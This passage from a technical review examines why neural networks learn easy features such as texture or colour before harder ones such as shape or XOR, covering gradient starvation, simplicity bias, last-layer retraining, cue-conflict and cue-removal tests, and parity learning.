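Hermann and Lampinen compared whole layers using representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently two networks each represent pairs of inputs, then correlates those differences across the networks. A feature with a large share of the variance can dominate the result.

Suppose a layer represents only two independent binary features, one easy and one hard. The squared distance between its activations for two inputs grows by 10 if the inputs differ in the easy feature and by 1 if they differ in the hard one. These distances have a correlation of 0.995 (10/√101) with those from a network that represents only the easy feature, and 0.10 (1/√101) with those from a network that represents only the hard one. By this measure, the layer is almost identical to one that lacks the hard feature.

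Hermann and Lampinen found this pattern in their bit-vector networks. A network trained to report both features closely resembled one trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature. Networks that had learned the hard feature also resembled each other less. One reason is that two hidden units can compute XOR in different ways, for example by detecting "both bits" and "at least one bit", or by detecting "only the first" and "only the second". In the supplement's worked example, the distances between the four inputs under one solution correlate at −0.8 with those under the other, although both networks compute XOR perfectly.

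In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues show that networks trained on several hard features can look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. They warn that comparisons between artificial networks and brains may have the same problem. The image networks described earlier may be an example, since two texture-trained networks resembled each other less than two shape-trained ones did. Their low similarity score does not necessarily mean that they handled texture differently in a way that affected their answers.

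### How a learned feature can stop the learning of another

Once a network has fitted its labels, it learns little more from them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in the case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, let f be the network's output, and let m = y × f be the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct. The usual loss for one example and its slope are

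loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)  slope = −1 / (1 + eᵐ)

Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to this slope. The slope's size is 0.5 when the margin is 0, about 0.05 when the margin is 3, and 0.007 when it is 5, so examples that the network already classifies confidently have almost no effect on the weights.

Now suppose that two features x₁ and x₂ both equal y in every example, and that the output is f = w₁s₁x₁ + w₂s₂x₂. The strengths s₁ and s₂ are fixed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ start at zero. With small steps, the weights change at the rates

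dw₁/dt = s₁ / (1 + eᵐ)  dw₂/dt = s₂ / (1 + eᵐ)

Both rates contain the same factor, which shrinks as the margin grows, so a strong feature that raises the margin also slows learning of the weaker one. If s₁ is 3 and s₂ is 1, the strong feature supplies 90% of the margin throughout. When the margin reaches 5, the weak feature has contributed 0.5. Trained alone for the same time, it would have contributed 2.6.

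Exceptions change this. If the easy feature is right in only a share p of the examples, the best margin it can achieve alone is log(p / (1 − p)), and its own weight then stops changing. A hard feature that is always right still receives a gradient, equal to its strength multiplied by

2p(1 − p)

This factor is 0.5 at the start of training. Once the network has fitted the easy feature, the factor is 0.18 for p = 0.9, 0.02 for p = 0.99, and 0 for p = 1. The pressure to learn the hard feature therefore persists until the network starts to use it, unless there are no exceptions, in which case the pressure fades. This matches the difference between the Trifeature sets with a 90% match and those with a 100% match.

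Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general treatment. They say that feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j:

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Here zⱼ* is the response to feature j at the end of training and sᵢ is the strength of feature i. The theorem is that a stronger feature starves a weaker one in a two-class problem with two coupled features. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights. Its "features" are mathematical directions in the network's response to its training data, and they need not correspond to colour or shape. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem describes the end of training and does not explicitly show gradients shrinking along the way.

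If confident answers cause starvation, a penalty on confidence should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. They tested it on coloured handwritten digits, where colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so digit shape predicted the training labels only 75% of the time, less often than colour did. The ordinary network's reliance on colour is therefore no evidence that it learned an easier feature over a more reliable one. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned their settings with access to the test conditions.

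How strong must an easy feature be to come first? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for the first stage of training in a simplified model:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the misleading and the intended feature, and α measures how often the misleading one agrees with the label. At an agreement of 95%, it needs to be only 11% stronger to be learned faster. Reliability thus enters the race as one factor, which strength can outweigh.

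### Networks that ignored half of the picture

The most extreme early results came from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). The paper defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature. Each image in its image test had a handwritten MNIST digit stacked above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks.

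Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy on images that paired a digit with a photograph. Randomly swapping the photographs between images had no effect on the networks' answers, while swapping the digits reduced them to guessing. Yet the photographs were informative, since one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. Digit and photograph always agreed in the training images, so the experiment doesn't show what networks learn when the two sometimes disagree. It also tested only the networks' outputs, so it can't show whether the networks failed to represent the photographs' content or represented it without using it.

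Shah and colleagues also trained networks on data in which a linear feature could correctly classify 95% of the examples and each of many nonlinear features could classify all of them. As in the bit-vector experiment, the networks were fully connected and the inputs were artificial lists of numbers. The networks relied only on the linear feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, although they could reach 100% when the linear feature was missing.

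Gradient starvation in its simple form does not explain these cases, because the exceptions, the examples that the easy feature gets wrong, should have maintained a gradient on the hard feature. For the bit vectors, with an easy feature that is right 80% of the time and a hard one that is right 90% of the time, the formula leaves about two thirds of the initial gradient on the hard feature, assuming that some unit already computes it. The results probably differ from this prediction because no unit computed the XOR at the start, so training had to build it first, and because the networks could fit the exceptions by memorising them.

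Shah and colleagues' accuracies support the second explanation. Their networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, but only 94.0% to 94.9% of new ones. They had fitted most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong, without learning a rule that generalised. In the bit-vector experiment, an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 leaves about 51 exceptions among 256 examples, which a network with hundreds of hidden units can easily memorise. The loss is then low, so there is still little gradient for learning the hard feature.

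*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* reports that, on texture images, networks learned from a few low-frequency components, which correspond to gradual changes in brightness, and neglected many high-frequency components that together predicted the label better. A less reliable feature can therefore displace a more reliable one in images as well as in bit vectors, though this study compared groups of frequencies rather than colour, texture and shape.

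### Retraining only the last layer

If a hard feature is present but unused, a new final layer should be able to use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze all but the last layer, and replaced that layer with one fitted to a small set of images in which the easy feature no longer predicted the label. The new layer is essentially a linear probe used as the network's output layer.

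They tried it on handwritten digits in five classes, each with its own colour. The scores below are percentages for the worst-performing combination of class and colour:

| Training images in which colour matches the class | Ordinary network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

An ordinary network trained without any link between colour and class scored 94.5%. A network trained with colour matching class in 95% of images gave mostly wrong answers in the worst group. Its last hidden layer contained almost all the information needed to recognise the digits, but the network didn't use it.

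This result conflicts less with the conclusions of Hermann and Lampinen and of Shah and colleagues than Kirichenko and colleagues suggest. Recovering a feature after training does not show that training left it intact, and the experiment has no untrained network for comparison. Alain and Bengio's probes classified handwritten digits from randomly initialised layers with an error of only 2%. The 77.3% in the bottom row may therefore be a drop from a higher level before training, though the networks and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

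Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' stacked-image design with a small ResNet, using a second digit, an item of clothing or a CIFAR photograph as the harder half. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could read the harder half nearly as well as a network trained on that half alone. As a control, they trained networks only on the easy digits, then fitted a new last layer for the harder half. These networks scored 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs. When the halves always matched, ordinary training did clearly better than this control only for digits, where it scored 99%. For clothing and photographs, the new layer's accuracy therefore need not mean that the network had learned the harder half.

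*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and photographs and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It isolates the highest-ranking components of trained networks and finds that they respond to the photographs. This would mean that the networks represent the photographs without using them, even when there are no exceptions. But showing that components respond to the photographs is weaker than showing that they can tell cars from trucks accurately.

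Earlier training can also supply the missing feature. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the birds appear against the matching background. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 74.9% in the worst group, and retraining its last layer raised this to 92.9%. Without ImageNet, the scores were 6.9% and 53.9%. Training only a new last layer on an ImageNet network that had never seen Waterbirds gave 88.7%, so the network probably had most of the recovered information about birds before it trained on Waterbirds. On a much larger set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few blond people were men, retraining the last layer gave 85.0% in the worst group even without ImageNet.

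Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) narrowed the claim further in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found that last-layer retraining works mainly because the retraining images have a better balance of groups, and that it brought no improvement when the balance matched that of the original training set. A network may therefore be able to represent a feature but not use it until the last layer is retrained on better-balanced data.

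*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the training images had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on harmless lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some units responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch when one was present. Retraining the last layer can change the weight given to such a unit, but it cannot separate the two features within it. Le and colleagues caution that their maps of what each unit responds to may not be accurate.

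Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network shifts it partly from texture towards shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this to a ResNet-50, using images with replaced textures, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave a shape bias of 81.4%. Retraining the last layer achieved about a fifth of that increase, so most of the change required different features, not just different weights on the existing ones.

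### When to expect which outcome

The answer depends most on whether the easy feature ever predicts the wrong label in the training set, whether the network can memorise those examples, and whether the hard feature can be decoded from the network before training starts.

The amount of data affects the second condition. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, where a description is a rule plus a list of corrections. A complex rule takes longer to state but needs fewer corrections, so it gives a shorter description only above a certain number of examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

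Applied to the bit vectors, the theory implies a minimum number of bits that a network must need to encode XOR. Correcting a rule's errors takes 0.72 bits per example if the rule is right 80% of the time, and 0.47 if it is right 90% of the time. Over 256 examples, the hard feature saves about 65 bits, while naming the correct pair among 120 takes only 7. An ideal compressor that could state an XOR in few bits would therefore choose the hard feature. For the theory to fit, encoding the XOR rule must take the network at least 58 bits more than naming the pair.

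More data should therefore help, but not equally in every network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained fully connected networks and transformers on versions of XOR generalised to many bits. The fully connected networks learned the most complex features better with more examples. Transformers coped better with unreliable features, but within a fixed number of training steps they sometimes did worse with more examples because they learned more slowly.

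A convolutional network trained on a large set of photographs is more likely to represent a hard feature faintly, or to leave it unused, than to lack it altogether. Easy cues usually fail in some photographs, the failures are too varied to memorise easily, and even random layers make many features partly readable. An easy feature is most likely to push out a hard one when the easy one never fails, or when the training set is small and the network has to learn the hard one from scratch. The bit-vector experiment combined a small training set with a hard feature that was unreadable at the start. Repeating it with many more examples, and probing both features throughout training, would show how much of the displacement was due to memorisation.

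## Does a network use what can be read from it?

A network's answers reflect only part of what a linear probe can read from its layers. The clearest evidence comes from Hermann and colleagues' tests on the cue-conflict images. Probes on the last convolutional layers identified the shape in 77.9% of these images for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, but the networks' answers matched the shape in only 19.3% and 16.3%.

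This comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the probes were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks only on photographs. But the same disadvantage applies to texture. The networks' answers matched the texture about half as often as the probes' did, and the shape only about a quarter as often. Both networks' answers therefore reflect much less of the readable shape than of the readable texture.

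### Which cue wins in a conflict

Geirhos and colleagues designed the cue-conflict test to find out which of two cues decides an answer. They showed the images to ten people for a fifth of a second each, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing. The participants then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet categories onto the 16. The score is

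shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape and n_texture are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Like ResNet-50, the other three networks scored far below people, with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of participants, whom the researchers told to ignore the shape, still showed a substantial shape bias.

The shape-bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, so a network can score higher by recognising texture less often, without recognising shape more often. Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained to identify how far a picture was rotated, fitted a new ImageNet classifier to its features, and tested it. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% with ordinary training. But its answers matched the shape only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%) and matched the texture much less often (29.8%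 against 48.2%).

### How training changes the answers

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet by giving each photograph the style of a random painting. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%, so the same architecture can classify mainly by shape. Small patches were no longer enough to identify the images well. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches had the right category among its top five predictions for only 10.0% of stylised images, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. But the stylised training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%.

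Hermann and colleagues tested whether networks learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with either shape or texture as the label, and varied the amount of training data from 5% to 100%. On the Navon figures, which give the fairest comparison, both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer images and fewer passes through them.

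The texture bias of ImageNet networks must then come largely from something else, and the way the training images are prepared turns out to matter a great deal. Hermann and colleagues added one change after another to the training of ResNet-50. All figures are percentages:

| Training procedure (changes accumulate) | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
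| Ordinary random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Distortions in 75% of images instead of 50% | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| 270 passes through the data instead of 90 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Here, most of the gain in shape bias comes from more shape answers. If texture answers had fallen to 23.3% but shape answers had stayed at 11.7%, the shape bias would have reached only 33.4%.

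These changes alter how reliably each cue predicts the label during training. Larger crops keep more of the outline, which makes shape more predictive. Blur and noise damage fine patterns and make texture less predictive. Colour distortion may work for a different reason. Style transfer copies the texture picture's colours along with its patterns, so a network that relies less on colour will give fewer "texture" answers.

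Architecture had a smaller effect. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, compared with 20.2% for a version that used local attention in place of convolution. Texture bias therefore depends heavily on the data and augmentation, and is only weak evidence that texture is intrinsically easier for a convolutional network.

### Keeping only the shape or texture units

Islam and colleagues looked inside the network for signs that it uses shape and texture information. They ranked the units in ResNet-50's last stage by how closely each one tracked shape or texture, kept only the top few per cent for one of the two, and trained new read-outs on those units to draw silhouettes and label objects. The read-outs did better on the texture units when the network had been trained on ImageNet, and better on the shape units when it had been trained on Stylized ImageNet.

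Islam and colleagues conclude that the second network relies more on its shape units. But each read-out learned new weights for the units it received, so the experiment, much like a probe, measures what a read-out can extract from those units. It does not test which units the network's own classifier uses.

Their other experiment, which switches units off without any retraining, comes closer to testing use, although it still concerns the read-outs. The results are mixed. In the network trained on Stylized ImageNet, removing the top 300 shape units lowered the score for labelled objects from 53.7 to 25.8, and removing the top 300 texture units lowered it to 27.9. In the ImageNet network, texture units mattered very slightly more (37.6 against 38.0). For silhouettes, the results were the reverse of what the conclusion predicts. Removing shape units did more damage in the ImageNet network (61.6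 against 66.3), and removing texture units did more in the Stylized ImageNet network (55.0 against 58.6).

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues challenge the texture-bias account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (NeurIPS 2025). They object that the texture in a cue-conflict image also carries colours and pieces of contour. The texture covers the background too, so a network that sums local evidence over the whole image receives more evidence for the texture category. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

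A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues fits the second objection. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. However, they considered these images harder to interpret, because their shape and texture are less clearly distinct.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories and suppressed global shape by shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of patches, local shape by shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, and colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the results. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that they kept:

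| Observer | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
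| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Removing local shape hurt performance most in every row. The same was true on average across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a ResNet-50 kept 24% of its accuracy without local shape and 62% without texture. The network relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras, corn and stone walls.

Newer networks are generally less vulnerable, but the architecture alone does not explain this. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, and the old ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe both perform about as well as a vision transformer, while EfficientNet is as vulnerable as the basic ResNet-50. The subject of the training images also matters. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

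### What shuffling and smoothing destroy

The numbers 0.24 and 0.62 do not measure the relative importance of shape and texture, because the treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the original edge structure, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the fine local variation they used to measure texture. Gaussian blur left 35% of that variation, but it preserved only 66% of the edge structure, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Stronger smoothing thus removes more shape as well as more texture.

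Shuffling also adds straight edges where unrelated patches meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied the borders from a shuffled image onto the intact original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy on intact images with the borders added and 6.9% on fully shuffled ones. The borders alone therefore caused about half of the total loss, but some of that half may be due to damaged shape, because the borders also interrupt the object's contours.

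A further difficulty is that shuffling damages local detail even for a network that ignores how the patches are arranged. Suppose a network classifies from separate windows w pixels wide, and the shuffled patches are p pixels wide. The share of windows that contain no cut is

((p − w + 1) / p)²

A 6 × 6 grid divides a 224-pixel image into patches about 37 pixels wide and leaves only 2% of 33-pixel windows whole. A 3 × 3 grid gives patches about 75 pixels wide and leaves 33% of the windows whole. BagNet-33 uses 33-pixel windows and has a top-five accuracy of 86.4% on ImageNet, but we should expect it to do badly on the 6 × 6 grid too. The large drop in the table therefore shows that networks need intact detail a few dozen pixels across. Burgert and colleagues call such detail local shape, but much of it would count as texture for someone who contrasts texture with the outline of the whole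 object.

### How both results can be true of one network

Forced choice shows which cue wins when two disagree, while cue removal shows how much accuracy depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it. The same network can therefore appear texture-biased in one test and shape-dependent in the other. Suppose a network adds up 3 points of evidence from local contours, 1 from fine surface patterns and 1 from the overall outline, and needs 2 points to reach the right answer. Smoothing removes only the surface patterns and leaves 4 points, so the network succeeds. Shuffling the image in small patches leaves only the surface patterns, worth 1 point, so it fails. In a cue-conflict image, if style transfer carries over local contours as well as surface patterns, the texture category gets 4 points and the shape category gets 1 from the outline. The network then chooses the texture category, although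 3 of those 4 points come from local contours.

Style transfer plausibly carries over local contours. It represents style by which channels of a network are active together, regardless of where in the image, and some of those channels respond to small parts of objects. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows cue-conflict images in which shape and texture are imperfectly separated.

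*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), a follow-up to Burgert and colleagues' work, also distinguishes which cue dominates when shape and texture conflict from which cues a network relies on in ordinary recognition. It notes that the measured preference depends on how recognisable and how balanced the two cues are. The two kinds of test therefore measure different things, and neither result refutes the other.

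### Do networks use the arrangement of parts?

Scrambling a network's features instead of the pixels avoids damaging the parts. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) trained a base network whose units each depend on a limited patch of the image, from 11 to 227 pixels wide. They then froze it and passed its features to a second network, either in their original positions or scrambled. The base network always processes an intact image, so scrambling changes only where its features appear.

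In these experiments, convolutional networks could use fairly long-range spatial relations, up to an intermediate scale. How much they did so depended on the images. When the base network's patches were small, adding a second network that could combine features across positions helped greatly with line sketches, which have no texture, but only a little with animal photographs and ImageNet. Strategies differed even between ImageNet classes. Because the second network was trained specifically to combine the features, these results show what convolutional networks can learn, but are less direct evidence of what a standard ImageNet network does.

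*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 existing networks with pairs of generated images. The two images in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it picks the correct category, out of nine, for both images. A network that gives both the same answer because they contain the same pieces scores zero.

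ResNet-50 named both images correctly in 16.67% of pairs. Guessing would succeed in about 1.2% (1/81), and the three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so ResNet-50 makes some use of the arrangement. Requiring both answers to be correct lowers the score. A network that named 41% of single images correctly would name both correctly in about 17% of pairs if its errors were independent.

Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can evidently learn to ignore texture without getting better at recognising how parts fit together. Across all the networks, differences in shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variance in the anagram score.

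The best results came from vision transformers trained on unlabelled images, such as DINOv2, or on images paired with text, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. The training mattered more than the transformer design. Of two transformers with the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on category labels scored 23.61% and SigLIP scored 77.78%. Part of the gap may be because SigLIP learned from a much wider range of pictures than ImageNet contains, and so was more familiar with the style of the test images, which resemble black paintings on a grey background.

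Doshi and colleagues also tested directly what DINOv2 uses, by changing its computation and observing its answers. Its score dropped sharply when each patch in a middle layer could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked these short-range exchanges and kept the longer ones. DINOv2 therefore needs long-range comparisons to recognise the arrangements.

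ResNet-50 has no attention to restrict, so they could not apply this test to it and compared its activations for different images instead. Up to the last layer, two images made of the same pieces produced more similar activations than two images of the same category made of different pieces. ResNet-50 may still represent the arrangement of the pieces faintly, since a comparison of whole layers mostly reflects the features that vary most.

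## Is an easy feature one that needs few steps of computation?

The number of steps a feature needs only partly explains how easily a network learns it. Of colour, texture and shape, colour needs the fewest steps and is the easiest to read. But a network may learn one feature far more readily than another that needs the same number of steps. The two may differ in signal strength (how much the input changes with the feature), spatial reach (how far apart the relevant pixels are), the number of examples needed to learn them, or the number of ways a network can compute them.

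A feature's minimum depth is the fewest successive nonlinear layers that a network of a given kind needs to compute it, and it depends heavily on the kind of network. If a hidden layer can be as wide as necessary and each of its units receives the whole input, one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so every continuous feature has a minimum depth of zero or one. The minimum depth exceeds one only when the units are restricted, for example by the small kernels of a convolutional layer.

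### Two bits or ten

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so the parity of two bits is their XOR. One hidden layer is enough for any number of bits. Let s be the number of 1s among k bits, and let the hidden layer have k threshold units, which output either 1 or 0. The first unit, h₁, outputs 1 if s is at least 1, the second if s is at least 2, and so on. Adding them with alternating signs gives the parity:

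parity = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … ± hₖ

If seven of ten bits are 1, the first seven units output 1 and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. For an even number of 1s, the terms cancel to 0. Two bits need two hidden units and ten bits need ten, but both networks have a single hidden layer. Both need that layer, because holding eight of the bits at 0 would turn a linear rule for ten bits into a linear rule for XOR, and no such rule exists.

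Learning a parity is harder than computing it, because the network must also find out which bits determine the label. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, gave networks n random bits and used the parity of k of them as the label. When n is 30, there are 435 possible sets of bits if k is 2 and about 30 million if k is 10.

Finding most of the relevant bits does not raise a network's accuracy above chance. If the network has found nine of the ten, their parity matches the label only when the tenth bit is 0, which happens half the time. Gradient descent has the same difficulty because each step depends on an average over examples, and these averages contain very little information about which bits are relevant. Barak and colleagues cite a known lower bound of n^Ω(k) steps for gradient descent with a constant level of noise, where the exponent grows in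 proportion to k, the number of relevant bits. The bound holds for every architecture, so adding layers does not avoid it.

In the experiments, with up to 30 bits and parities of two, three or four of those bits, the number of training steps grew roughly as the bound predicts. Networks with one hidden layer were among those that learned the task. In most designs the error hardly changed for a long time and then fell quickly.

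A small number of examples contains enough information to identify the ten relevant bits. Each label supplies at most one bit of information, and singling out one of 30 million sets takes about 25, compared with 9 for one of 435 pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can learn from so few examples. If the labels have no errors, each example gives one linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination finds the relevant bits once there are enough independent equations, and 30 are always enough for 30 input bits. Gradient descent averages over many examples, which loses most of the information in the individual equations. Ten-bit parity is therefore hard for gradient descent in particular, and how hard can't be inferred from the minimum depth or from the number of examples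 an ideal learner would need.

The number of ways to compute a parity also grows with the number of bits, while the minimum depth stays the same. The hidden units can work from a sum in which each bit is either added or subtracted, because changing a bit's sign doesn't change whether the sum is odd. If a sum and its negative count as one, there are two such sums for two bits and 512 for ten. Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature with several possible solutions can end up spread over more directions of a layer, which makes it fainter. This can also happen without any change in minimum depth.

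This makes it harder to interpret the experiment with lists of 32 bits, in which a network favoured a linear feature over a more reliable XOR. The XOR needed one more nonlinear layer, but the network also had to find the right pair of bits among 120, and it could compute the XOR in more than one way. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes of the preference.

The parity construction works only if hidden units receive every relevant bit. If parity is written as +1 or −1 and multiplied by the output of a unit that ignores one of the relevant bits, the product averages to zero, because flipping that bit reverses the parity and leaves the unit unchanged. A weighted sum of such units is therefore uncorrelated with the parity and cannot compute it. A network whose units each receive only a few neighbouring bits has to work in stages, for example by taking the XOR of neighbouring pairs,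 then of neighbouring results, which takes three rounds for eight bits. The same feature therefore has a minimum depth of one if units receive all the relevant bits, and more if they receive only a few neighbouring ones.

### A stronger signal at the same depth

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, set out to separate predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, which is how readily a network can extract it. They generated artificial examples with two features, a "core" feature that predicts the label well and a "shortcut" that predicts it less well or equally well. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the shortcut. Each number follows a normal distribution with mean y × μ and standard deviation 1. Its sign matches the label with probability

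ρ = ½ × [1 + erf(μ / √2)]

where erf is the error function from statistics. This probability is the feature's predictivity. It is 0.9 when μ is 1.28, for example. The network does not receive z_s and z_c directly but a list of 100 numbers:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c are the amplifications. Raising α_s makes the input change more when the shortcut changes, but adds no information about the label. Both features can still be recovered with a linear rule, so each has a minimum depth of zero whatever the amplification.

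To find out which feature a trained network relied on, the researchers tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and calculated

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

where n is the number of test points and ŷ is the network's answer. If the answers count as 1 or 0, a network that uses only the shortcut scores 1 for reliance and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. The subtraction is necessary because the two features were correlated, so even the best classifier relied on the shortcut to some extent.

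When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, fully connected ReLU networks relied more on the more strongly amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Linear networks showed relatively little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. At an amplification ratio of 64, the bias grew with the number of layers, although neither feature required any nonlinear layers.

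The same thing happened with images. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions and used the colour of each to encode one of the two features. They trained an 18-layer ResNet and varied the area of the circle, whose colour encoded the shortcut. The larger the circle, the more the network relied on it. At four times the base area, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's. Both features require the same kind of computation, finding an object and reading its colour. If anything, the network has to combine information from a wider area of the image to recognise the larger object.

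The manipulation is less well controlled with photographs. In pictures of birds on land or water, the researchers enlarged the bird or altered the background by removing patches, colour or fine detail, or by adding noise. Networks then correctly classified more of the birds whose background pointed to the wrong answer. Most of these changes weaken the background as a signal, but some may also make the background harder to recognise.

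### Burying a feature under random layers

An appendix to the same paper comes closest to varying depth directly. The researchers passed a feature through a stack of random tanh layers before adding it to the input, and they call the number of layers the nesting. They gave both features the same amplification and increased the nesting of the core feature only, leaving the shortcut with none. The networks preferred the shallow feature to the deeply nested one. The paper shows the result, averaged over three runs, as a heatmap without printed values, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

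This result may not show that networks prefer features that need fewer steps, because nesting may not have increased the minimum depth at all. To predict the label, a network has to recover only the sign of z_c. The random layers have no constant terms, and tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), so reversing the sign of z_c reverses the sign of every number that comes out of the stack. In wide random layers of this type, two vectors less than 90 degrees apart tend to stay less than 90 degrees apart. The outputs for positive values of z_c should therefore lie on roughly the same side, with those for negative values opposite them, so a linear rule could still separate them.

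Nesting bends the feature's path through the 100-dimensional input, so less of its variation lies along any one direction and the signal available to a linear rule is weaker. The networks may have avoided the nested feature for that reason, which is the same explanation as for amplification. A clearer test would need a feature whose sign no linear rule can determine, with its strength held constant as the number of required layers increases.

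### Why strength and frequency matter

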